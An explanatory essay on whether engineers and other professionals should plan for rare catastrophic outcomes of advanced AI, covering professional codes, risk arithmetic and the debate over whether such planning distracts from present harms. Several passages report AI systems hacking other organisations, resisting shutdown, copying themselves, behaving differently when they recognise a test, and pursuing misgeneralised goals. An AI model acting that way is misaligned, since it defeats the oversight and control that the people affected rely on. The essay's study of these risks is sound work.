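# Should engineers and other professionals plan for unlikely but catastrophic outcomes of advanced AI?

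## What the question is

Whether engineers and other professionals should plan for unlikely but catastrophic outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question of professional ethics and risk management. It concerns the people who build AI systems, approve their release or oversee their use, including machine-learning engineers, managers, outside evaluators, government inspectors, and the staff who connect AI systems to hospitals or power grids. Aircraft designers and nuclear engineers have planned for rare disasters for decades, but AI developers have a much shorter history to draw on, and their technology changes within months.

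The question reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how likely extinction was or who should reduce the risk. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed when the center announced the statement. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the public had given little thought to pandemics before COVID-19, and argued for setting up institutions before AI caught anyone off guard. He also wanted industry and governments to deal with present harms such as misinformation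 at the same time.

The debate returned in September 2026. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. An Anthropic researcher had resigned days earlier over similar fears. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that their models hacked into other organisations' systems, though some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of how soon a catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one is.

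### The outcomes at issue

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also count cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. They name three conditions: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and someone must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. The tendency can arise without malice. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but differed from the one the researchers intended.

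Some experts think a catastrophic loss of control of AI is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention because of how bad it would be. Experiments can measure some of the relevant abilities, such as resisting shutdown, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the assessment of this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

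AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks are harms that people intend, with AI supplying skill or speed they would otherwise lack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders attackers. Even so, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic reported the same year that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had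 used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

An AI system that helps run an energy network, a hospital or a payment system can cause a critical failure by making an error that spreads, even if nobody is hostile and the AI hasn't escaped human control. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way, although there is still little evidence of this from deployed systems. Such shared failures would matter because engineers commonly rely on backups for safety. If two backups each fail once in a hundred times, and fail independently, both fail together once in ten thousand. If both depend on the same flawed model, the chance of losing both may be close to one in a hundred.

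All of these outcomes depend on what AI agents can do. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions toward a goal with little or no human oversight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a safety plan designed for today's agents will soon be out of date.

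AI models' judgment lags behind their other abilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. These gaps offer planners little comfort, since an agent does not need good research taste to break into a server. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

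### Probability, impact and cost

Risk combines probability, which is how likely an event is within a stated period, and impact, which is how much harm it would do. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. The opportunity cost of spending time or money on one thing is the value of the best alternative use.

Suppose a company that operates the control software for a regional power grid has $1 million to spend on safety this year. It could pay for a repair that would prevent a routine fault, or for a response plan that would halve the damage from a long blackout. The fault has a 50 per cent chance of occurring and would cost $4 million, so the repair would save $2 million on average. The blackout has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring and would cost $5 billion, an expected loss of $5 million, so the plan would save $2.5 million on average. The plan is the better purchase, and its opportunity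 cost is the $2 million that the repair would have saved.

Suppose the true chance of the blackout is 1 in 2,000. The plan then saves $1.25 million, and the repair is the better choice. The company probably has years of records on the routine fault but may have none on the blackout, yet a twofold difference in the blackout's very small probability can change the decision. Expected loss is also an average, so it suits an insurer with thousands of policies much better than it suits a harm so large that nobody would be left to recoup the loss.

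A low-probability, high-impact outcome, or tail risk, is an event that people judge unlikely in a given period but that would cause very great harm. The length of the period matters because a constant chance of 1 in 1,000 each year adds up to about 3 per cent over a thirty-year career.

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death or comparable damage, though authors draw the line in different places. Existential risk means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues give a permanent dystopia as an example of such a loss. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild and learn from what went wrong. Much of engineering safety depends on that kind of learning, which would be impossible after an existential disaster.

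### Preventing, limiting and responding

Prevention makes a disaster less likely, while other measures reduce the damage if one happens. Contingency planning means deciding in advance what would signal a dangerous event, who would act, and with what means.

When an AI agent manages a company's cloud servers, engineers try to prevent trouble by testing the agent before release and denying it permission to rent new machines on its own. They limit the damage it could do if it misbehaves anyway by restricting its access and storing backups where it cannot reach them. A contingency plan specifies which log entries would be signs that the agent may have copied itself elsewhere, who is on duty at three in the morning, and whether that person may shut the agent down without waiting for a vice-president. If a hospital depends on the same servers, the plan also covers how the hospital will keep running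 in the meantime.

Bengio and colleagues expect preventive measures to fail in some cases, and they think managing a possible loss of control could take substantial preparation. How much a response plan can achieve depends on whether recovery is possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. If control can be regained, an hour saved by good preparation may be worth a great deal. A plan for the other cases has to work before control is lost for good. Asking professionals to "plan for catastrophe" may therefore mean asking for very different jobs, from writing an emergency procedure to withholding a product until its makers can show that it is safe.

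### What a professional owes

Everyone has some responsibility for the risks they impose on others. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man had built a haystack close to a neighbour's cottages. People warned him over several weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned. He argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a prudent man, a duty that did not depend on expertise.

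Professionals owe more than ordinary members of the public do. An engineer can recognise hazards that the public cannot see, and the public has to trust work it cannot check, as passengers do when they board an aircraft without inspecting the wings. The engineer's role also carries authority over some decisions and an obligation to raise the alarm about others. A passer-by who notices a crack in a bridge does well to report it, but an engineer whose job is to inspect that bridge has failed if the crack goes unreported, and not having thought to look makes the failure worse.

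The standard of care is the level of caution that law or a profession expects of a competent practitioner. For many years, English courts judged doctors by asking whether a responsible body of fellow doctors would have done the same. In 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court dropped that test for the duty to warn patients of risks and asked instead what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. The change matters for AI because the two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. If few companies plan for disasters, a developer that does no planning looks normal compared with other developers, but the people who would suffer the disaster might consider it careless.

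AI work fits this picture of a profession only partly. Its practitioners have special knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour a model will pick up in training. Many engineers in the field hold no licence that a professional body could take away, though some belong to societies with codes of ethics. Roles are also unclear, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third install it. Common practice is only starting to form. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and most such efforts remained voluntary.

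### Three questions and four positions

Arguments about planning for AI catastrophe often treat three questions as one: whether there is a duty to plan, who holds it, and how much effort it demands. Someone can believe firmly in the duty but think that it falls on governments, and that individual engineers owe only honest reports of what they see. Even an engineer who accepts the duty personally may think that two days a year are enough to fulfil it. Evidence that settles one question may not settle the others. For instance, a high estimate of the danger strengthens the case that somebody must act, but it does not show that the duty falls on a software tester with no say over the release date.

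One view is that people with special knowledge of a hazardous system, and some power over it, have a professional duty to prepare for its worst failures, even improbable ones. The distraction argument is that focusing on future AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from harms AI does now. Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) mentions job losses and discrimination against minorities among those harms. A third view, based on opportunity cost, is that the danger may be real but the same effort would do more good on other problems, or later, when engineers understand the systems better. A fourth is that developers should slow down or stop because the danger is too great for planning alone. One insider estimates a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade.

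## The case for a professional duty to plan

Those who believe that professionals have a duty to plan for AI catastrophe can put their case as an argument in five steps:

1. Engineers must put the safety of the public first.
2. Safety includes protection against failures that are rare but severe.
3. Advanced AI may produce failures of that kind.
4. The people who build advanced AI are best placed to foresee them.
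5. Those people must therefore plan for such failures, in proportion to the expected harm.

A person can accept this argument without thinking a disaster is likely. An engineer who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 can agree with every line, and so can one who thinks AI will do far more good than harm. People plan for aircraft crashes even though they are glad to have aircraft. But the first four lines do not establish the conclusion, because a person may foresee a danger better than anyone else and still be unable to do anything about it. They also give no reason why effort should rise with the expected harm.

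### Public safety comes first

According to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics*, early engineering codes put clients and employers first and dealt with matters such as advertising and underbidding. That changed in 1974, when the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, an American body, adopted a code that made the health, welfare and safety of the public an engineer's paramount obligation. Nearly all engineering codes now do the same.

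The first canon in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics is that American engineers shall "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Faithful service to an employer or client comes fourth. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Members of IEEE, a large society for electrical and computer engineers, also agree to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

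The word "paramount" settles conflicts between the public and an employer, but it is less helpful when the public's safety conflicts with the public's other interests. NSPE's canon covers welfare as well as safety, and a hospital that delays an AI diagnostic tool while it plans for a remote disaster may leave some illnesses undetected. If safety outranked every benefit, nobody could build a bridge, so the canon doesn't support unlimited caution. It does forbid an engineer to trade the public's safety for an employer's profit or schedule.

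### Why safety includes rare failures

The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the UK, tells engineers in *Risk* to consider rare, severe events as well as frequent, minor ones, and not to discount weak signals without further thought. This guidance is broader than the canon, which an engineer could accept and still read as covering only the failures that experience has shown to be common. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, says that any competent form of risk management has to consider tail events.

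Engineers need to plan for rare failures because testing can miss them. They find frequent failures by using a system, and can fix them one at a time. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. Someone has to think of it in advance, because engineers will probably not learn of it from experience until it is too late.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note that intelligence and defence analysts routinely prepare for threats that do not yet exist. They argue that scientists would likewise be "remiss" not to analyse the tail risks of AI. Their argument does not require a high estimate of the risk, and some of the estimates they considered put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at a single-digit percentage.

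They argue in part that late preparation costs more. They cite a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, written for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also cite the early Internet, whose designers often left security out of its protocols, an omission that still causes problems. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because AI developers replace their models every few months and so have more chances to correct an early mistake. However, a habit of releasing models without a response plan could last through many generations of them.

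Hendrycks and Mazeika also propose a way to measure the value of extra safety. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* "nines" of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A success rate of 90 per cent is one nine, and 99.99 per cent is four. Each further nine makes failure ten times less likely. Most products reach a point where the remaining risk is acceptable, but they argue that existential risk has no such point, because a single failure would be permanent. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is a constant 1 in 100 each year, humanity can expect to last 100 years on average. One more nine makes that 1,000 years, and another makes it 10,000. They infer that the returns from additional nines do not diminish steeply.

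Whether that is right depends on how much weight one gives to future centuries. The first of those improvements cuts the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points, and the second by only 0.09. The second is worth about a tenth as much as the first to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, but ten times as much to someone who weighs every future century equally. The constant yearly risk is also a simplification, as Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge, and it poorly fits a technology that changes so quickly. Their reasoning makes tail risks a definite part of an AI engineer's work, but how large a part depends on a view of the future that engineers do not all share.

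### Whether AI belongs here, and who can see it coming

The premise that advanced AI may produce rare and severe failures is modest, since it requires only that such failures be possible. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) interviewed six AI researchers and philosophers about planning for such risks. Dan Weld of the University of Washington supported precautions but was uneasy about the implied premise that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He expected narrower systems to cause trouble long before that, and thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and its power to act. For example, Knight Capital's automated trading system lost $440 million in forty-five minutes, while AlphaGo, a much more intelligent program that plays the board game Go, had harmed no one.

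Weld's distinction between intelligence and the power to act supports the argument, which depends only on severe failures being possible, not on a superhuman mind. The two have also become harder to separate. In 2026, models with plenty of both hacked into other organisations' systems.

The claim about foresight needs more qualification, because developers can know a system well without knowing what it could do to the world. They see failed tests and odd behaviour in training months before outsiders do, and some of this never leaves the company. But a machine-learning engineer may know exactly how a model scores on a chemistry test and have no idea how hard it is to make a nerve agent. NSPE allows engineers to work only within their areas of competence, so an engineer in that position needs help from a chemist.

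Developers may also be poor judges of their own work. Mitcham (2021), in *Engineering Existential Risks*, draws on the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette to argue that technical experts persistently underestimate risk, and adds that they keep building technologies they themselves consider dangerous. Developers' early access to information is a good reason to make them look for dangers and report them, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable.

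Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, gives another reason to hold engineers responsible, which is that they help create the danger. Engineering ethics has mostly dealt with risks confined to a particular project, place or group of people, so Mitcham treats existential risk, which has no such limits, as a new category for the field. He complains that the philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI in *The Precipice* (2020), writes about technology but neglects the engineering behind it. The word "engineering" does not appear in the book's index. Mitcham thinks engineers who create existential risks are obliged to ensure that others with the skill to reduce those risks will be around in the future. He also suggests that engineers refuse projects that require plans beyond their competence.

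In *Temporal Limits on What Engineers Can Plan*, Davis (2019) argues that engineers, as engineers, can plan only a little further ahead than they can expect suitable engineers to be present, which is two or three generations. The paper's main example is the Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada, which its designers meant to hold nuclear waste safely for at least 10,000 years.

AI developers think in months or years, far short of Davis's limit, but his reasoning may still apply to them. Developers usually plan on the assumption that engineers can step in later, which would be impossible after an irreversible loss of control. If it does apply, developers may be unable to plan competently for some systems, and the professional course would be to decline to build them. Extending his reasoning from nuclear waste to AI is disputable, because developers can still plan to detect the danger while engineers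 are able to act.

### How much planning

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, produced the best-known statement of the argument's conclusion in its 2017 Asilomar AI Principles. One of the 23 principles is that AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, must be subject to "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

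Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Conn the principle was very reasonable. He said AI scientists disagreed about the size of the risk, but it was certainly not zero and the impact could be very high, so the field should take it seriously even if the danger was far off. He then qualified this, saying "not everybody, but the subcommunity should".

A duty to plan is easier to accept if it does not require every professional to do the planning. A hospital needs an emergency doctor on call at all hours, but it does not need every doctor to be on call. Similarly, the AI profession as a whole could owe the public a serious planning effort, while most of its members owed something smaller, such as passing on warnings and checking that somebody is doing the planning. This arrangement fails if the specialists who do the planning have no influence over what companies release,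 or if everyone assumes that these specialists exist and nobody checks.

Selman's other point, that the risk is not zero, is a weak reason to plan, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero and a duty to plan for everything possible would be absurd. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, agreed with the principle in general but found the word "commensurate" unclear. It could refer to the probability, the damage or the two multiplied together, and each reading might lead to a different response.

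Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, made a deeper criticism. He argued that the attention people give a risk should be proportional to the expected usefulness of that attention. Suppose planning would cut one hazard's expected loss of $10 million by 1 per cent and halve another's expected loss of $2 million. The same planning effort would save $100,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second. Under a literal reading of the Asilomar principle, the first hazard would still get more effort.

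Soares is right, and the conclusion of the five-step argument needs the same correction. Professionals should plan in proportion to the harm they can expect to prevent by planning. Defenders of the duty therefore have to show both that AI disasters are possible and that planning for them would work. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly advise researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much risk a solution would remove, how few people are working on the problem, and how much progress extra effort would bring.

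In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that uncertainty about timing favours early action, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They do not estimate how bad either would be. The comparison is persuasive for measures that take little effort, such as deciding who may shut a system down, but less so for measures that would hold back useful products for years.

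### What the codes ask of people who build AI

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for people who work in computing, replaced its 1992 code of ethics in 2018. It had nearly 100,000 members that year, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the revision, told Xconomy that the aim was to keep up with technological change, not to respond to any particular scandal.

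Section 2.5 of the new code (ACM, 2018) calls for "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible must reassess the risk frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". They must also report any issue that might result in major risk.

Under section 2.5, an unpredictable model requires extra work, and a developer who cannot do that work should not release the model. Developers therefore cannot rely on the common excuse that a model is too unpredictable for anyone to plan around. Most advanced AI falls under this rule.

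The rule still has weaknesses. It requires reassessment but doesn't specify what result should lead a company to withdraw a system, so a developer could reassess every week, watch the danger grow and still claim to have complied. It also mainly covers systems in use, although a model can do damage inside the company that is testing it. Other parts of the code help a little. ACM wants professionals to analyse systems' emergent properties, meaning behaviour that nobody designed into the parts, and to mitigate unintended harm as far as possible. ACM also says that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders fail to act on a risk, but only after a careful assessment, because misguided reports do harm too.

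British engineers have a newer text, the *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026), which the Royal Academy of Engineering shares with the Engineering Council. Its fifth principle mentions AI by name and says engineers should anticipate emergent consequences and possible misuse, and take proportionate precautions where harms could be serious or irreversible. This comes close to a duty to plan for AI catastrophe, but engineers need meet it only "as far as is reasonably practicable", and the two bodies present their principles as help with difficult decisions, not as rules. The Institution of Civil Engineers (2026) also extended its code to AI that year, but its guidance is for members who use AI tools rather than build them.

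None of these codes sets a probability below which an engineer may ignore a disaster. An engineer who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 could not learn from section 2.5 whether that is high enough to act on, and neither could one who believes it is 1 in 10 million.

Enforcement is also weak. An ACM committee rules on complaints, but the remedies depend on membership. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, adapted ACM's code for "AI professionals" in 2019 and kept the machine-learning rule word for word. Its penalties include suspension and expulsion, but an expelled researcher could keep working because AI developers need no licence.

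The reach of the codes is also unclear. AAAI addresses its code to anyone who uses AI in an impactful way, which nominally includes every researcher at every AI company, but it can discipline only its members. NSPE's code is for engineers, and Davis regards software engineering as a separate discipline from engineering. A mathematician who trains AI models may belong to none of these bodies. NSPE also directs its code at individuals, reasoning that people set policy within a business, but the decision to release a model may involve dozens of people.

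These gaps limit what the codes can do, but they weaken the moral argument less. An engineer who resigns from NSPE does not become free to endanger the public. The codes are evidence of what professions believe they owe, and the reasons for that belief also apply to people who never joined, because they too have special knowledge and the power to do harm. Under ACM's code, if a system becomes part of society's infrastructure before anyone has set suitable standards of care for it, computing professionals must see to it that someone develops those standards.

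### Unforeseen harm and unknown victims

A critic might reply that professional codes are about foreseeable harm to identifiable people. A structural engineer can calculate when a beam will fail and knows who will be standing under it. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI catastrophe, and its victims might be anyone, including people not yet born.

The point about victims is the weaker of the two. Aircraft designers do not know who will be on board in twenty years' time, and nobody thinks this reduces what they owe the passengers. Davis (2014), in *Does “public” mean an engineer's nation?*, argues that an engineer's public consists of everyone whose lack of information, knowledge, ability or time makes them vulnerable to the engineer's powers, regardless of citizenship, place or even time. Few people could check an AI model for themselves, so on this definition nearly everyone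 belongs to its developers' public. Engineering bodies do not go quite as far, but NSPE encourages its members to protect the environment for future generations, and the Royal Academy of Engineering wants engineers to avoid shifting risks onto them.

Foreseeability is harder, because people can foresee a harm without foreseeing its details. A developer who gives an AI agent access to a bank's payment system may not know which error will occur, but can foresee that an error might spread through thousands of accounts. That is enough to justify a limit on payments and a way to reverse them. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold developers responsible for harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful systems "whose behavior they cannot predict". Whether courts would agree depends on legal tests of reasonable care. The position seems fair as a matter of professional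 ethics, since the developer chose to release the system knowing how little anyone could predict about it.

Some harms will remain unimagined, even in outline, and it makes no sense to blame engineers for having no plan for them. The Engineering Council acknowledges that regulations and codes can deal only with anticipated events, and concludes that engineers should be open-minded and "avoid hiding behind regulations". A reasonable version of the duty would require engineers to look for unfamiliar dangers and to keep some general means of response, such as the ability to disconnect a system whatever has gone wrong with it.

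### Whether the duty has a limit

If engineers have a duty to plan in proportion to expected harm, and extinction is bad enough, then preventing it seems to take priority over everything else. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn that even a small probability of existential risk has a very large impact when multiplied by all the people affected, and that nothing could be more important than preventing it. An engineer who took this literally might never have a reason to fix an ordinary fault.

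Lin warned about the same multiplication, using the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or 1 in 100 million. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 lives, which is serious but no larger than many risks that transport engineers deal with. The problem arises when the calculation includes people who might live later. A trillion future people would raise the expected loss to 10,000 lives, and there is no obvious limit to how many should be counted. Much of the fear of a limitless duty therefore comes from counting possible future people. A person can reject that method and still think that the deaths of everyone now alive are worth planning against.

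Professional duties also have limits that do not depend on the arithmetic. Soares's test rules out planning that would achieve nothing, however large the danger. The rules on competence bar engineers from taking on work they cannot do well, and under Selman's division of labour most people in the field can spend most of their time on other work. The Engineering Council asks for decisions proportionate to the risk. These limits do not determine exactly how much a company should spend, but the duties of doctors and bridge inspectors cannot be reduced to a number either.

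For many individuals, the duty may be fairly small. A tester at an AI company who finds that a model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test should record the result, explain it to the people who decide on the release, and take it further if they ignore it. The tester does not need to become an expert on pandemics or estimate the value of the next thousand years.

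## The objection that planning for catastrophe distracts from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*, the journal *Nature* published an editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors' conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought such narratives encouraged countries to race to develop AI, brought technology companies more investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also complained that a small circle of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

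Many others have made the distraction argument, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, saw talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative, and that it distracted from what was important now. The philosopher David Thorstad accused politicians as well as companies, arguing that leaders can talk about distant dangers to hide their failure to deal with current ones.

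AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) treats long-term risks as serious but objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need governing.

### Whose attention is at stake

These critics make several different claims, some of which are about public attention. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023) that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. They thought refocusing on present concerns would also help prevent existential risks in the longer term.

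Other claims are about lawmakers, who can hold only a limited number of hearings each year. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from nearer threats, including cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also raises the question of whose fears set the agenda, since most of the people who warn of extinction live in rich countries, while misinformation campaigns have already done damage in Kenya.

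The harshest claim is that AI companies gain by steering the debate towards future risks. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate AI laboratories were using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan compared AI executives to people who want to profit from bringing fire to humanity and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

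Each of these claims could be true without the others. A parliament could neglect biased hiring software because its members were worried about extinction, even if voters still cared about bias. A company could also try to distract everyone from present harms and fail.

All three are mainly about public debate, but much of the planning that professionals may be obliged to do happens outside it. When a company decides who may shut down a misbehaving AI agent, it doesn't divert voters' or legislators' attention from present harms. An engineer could therefore accept the distraction argument and still write the shutdown procedure, as long as nobody publicized it. The work does take up engineers' time, but that is a separate objection. The distraction argument is stronger against public campaigns and laws aimed at future systems. Some planning does depend on such laws, because companies may not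 do it voluntarily.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally so that they can test each part. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets AI companies centre public discussion on future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
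2. If the talk has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The questions for each of the four effects are whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of catastrophe, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They add that some of the new money could go towards fixing present harms. A defender of the argument could reply that fear may still have increased investment, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of that effect, but they did not measure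 it.

They also doubt that talk of extinction gave executives their influence, though they concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms. Executives in many industries have dominated policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products. Many signatories of the extinction statement also didn't share the AI executives' financial interest. A defender of the objection could reply that an AI executive who warns of disaster may gain a reputation for honesty that tobacco executives never had, and therefore more say over the rules.

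Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer the debate. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also think that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. A defender of the objection could answer that a company may fix an embarrassing product and still lobby for rules that apply only to systems nobody has built.

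The companies disagree, however. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made the distraction argument, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*. So did Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. If every AI company profited from talk of extinction, both men would have had good reason to encourage it. A company that expects strict rules on advanced models may gain more by dismissing the danger.

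On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is good evidence about the governor's priorities but weaker evidence about lawmakers' time, because the legislature had already passed the vetoed bill and its members might have spent the hours it took on something else.

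The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it may not, because people who worry about extinction have to consider many ways in which AI could go wrong. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped with the extinction statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. If so, some of the same measures would reduce both. Swoboda and colleagues nonetheless accept that there are trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data may reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction.

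Risto Uuk and his co-authors conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they say their version of it may not match what any particular critic believes. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

Their version is too demanding in one respect, because it lists four effects and a critic needs only one of them to show that some distraction occurs. It is too easy to satisfy in another, because every subject takes some attention from others. To argue against planning for catastrophe, a critic needs the further premise that the attention it takes would have done more good if given to present harms. Whether that is true depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, so much of the dispute over distraction is about the size of the risk. Mitchell supports the premise by calling extinction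 very unlikely. People who agree with her will regard almost any time spent on it as wasted, but people who put the chance at 1 in 20 will not.

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, criticises the *Nature* editors on this point. He argues that people must be very sure before they set a catastrophic risk aside, because a mistake would do so much harm, and that the editors had not assembled the expertise to be sure. He also objects to their remarks about scientists' motives. People often attack those whose warnings threaten their interests, and a warning can be correct even if it serves someone's interests.

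### What happens to public concern

The claim about the public is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

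Three of the groups read five news headlines, each with a few lines of introductory text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a consistent *New York Times* style.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The ratings for immediate harms matter most here, because they should fall among people who have read about extinction if the distraction argument is right. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

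| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
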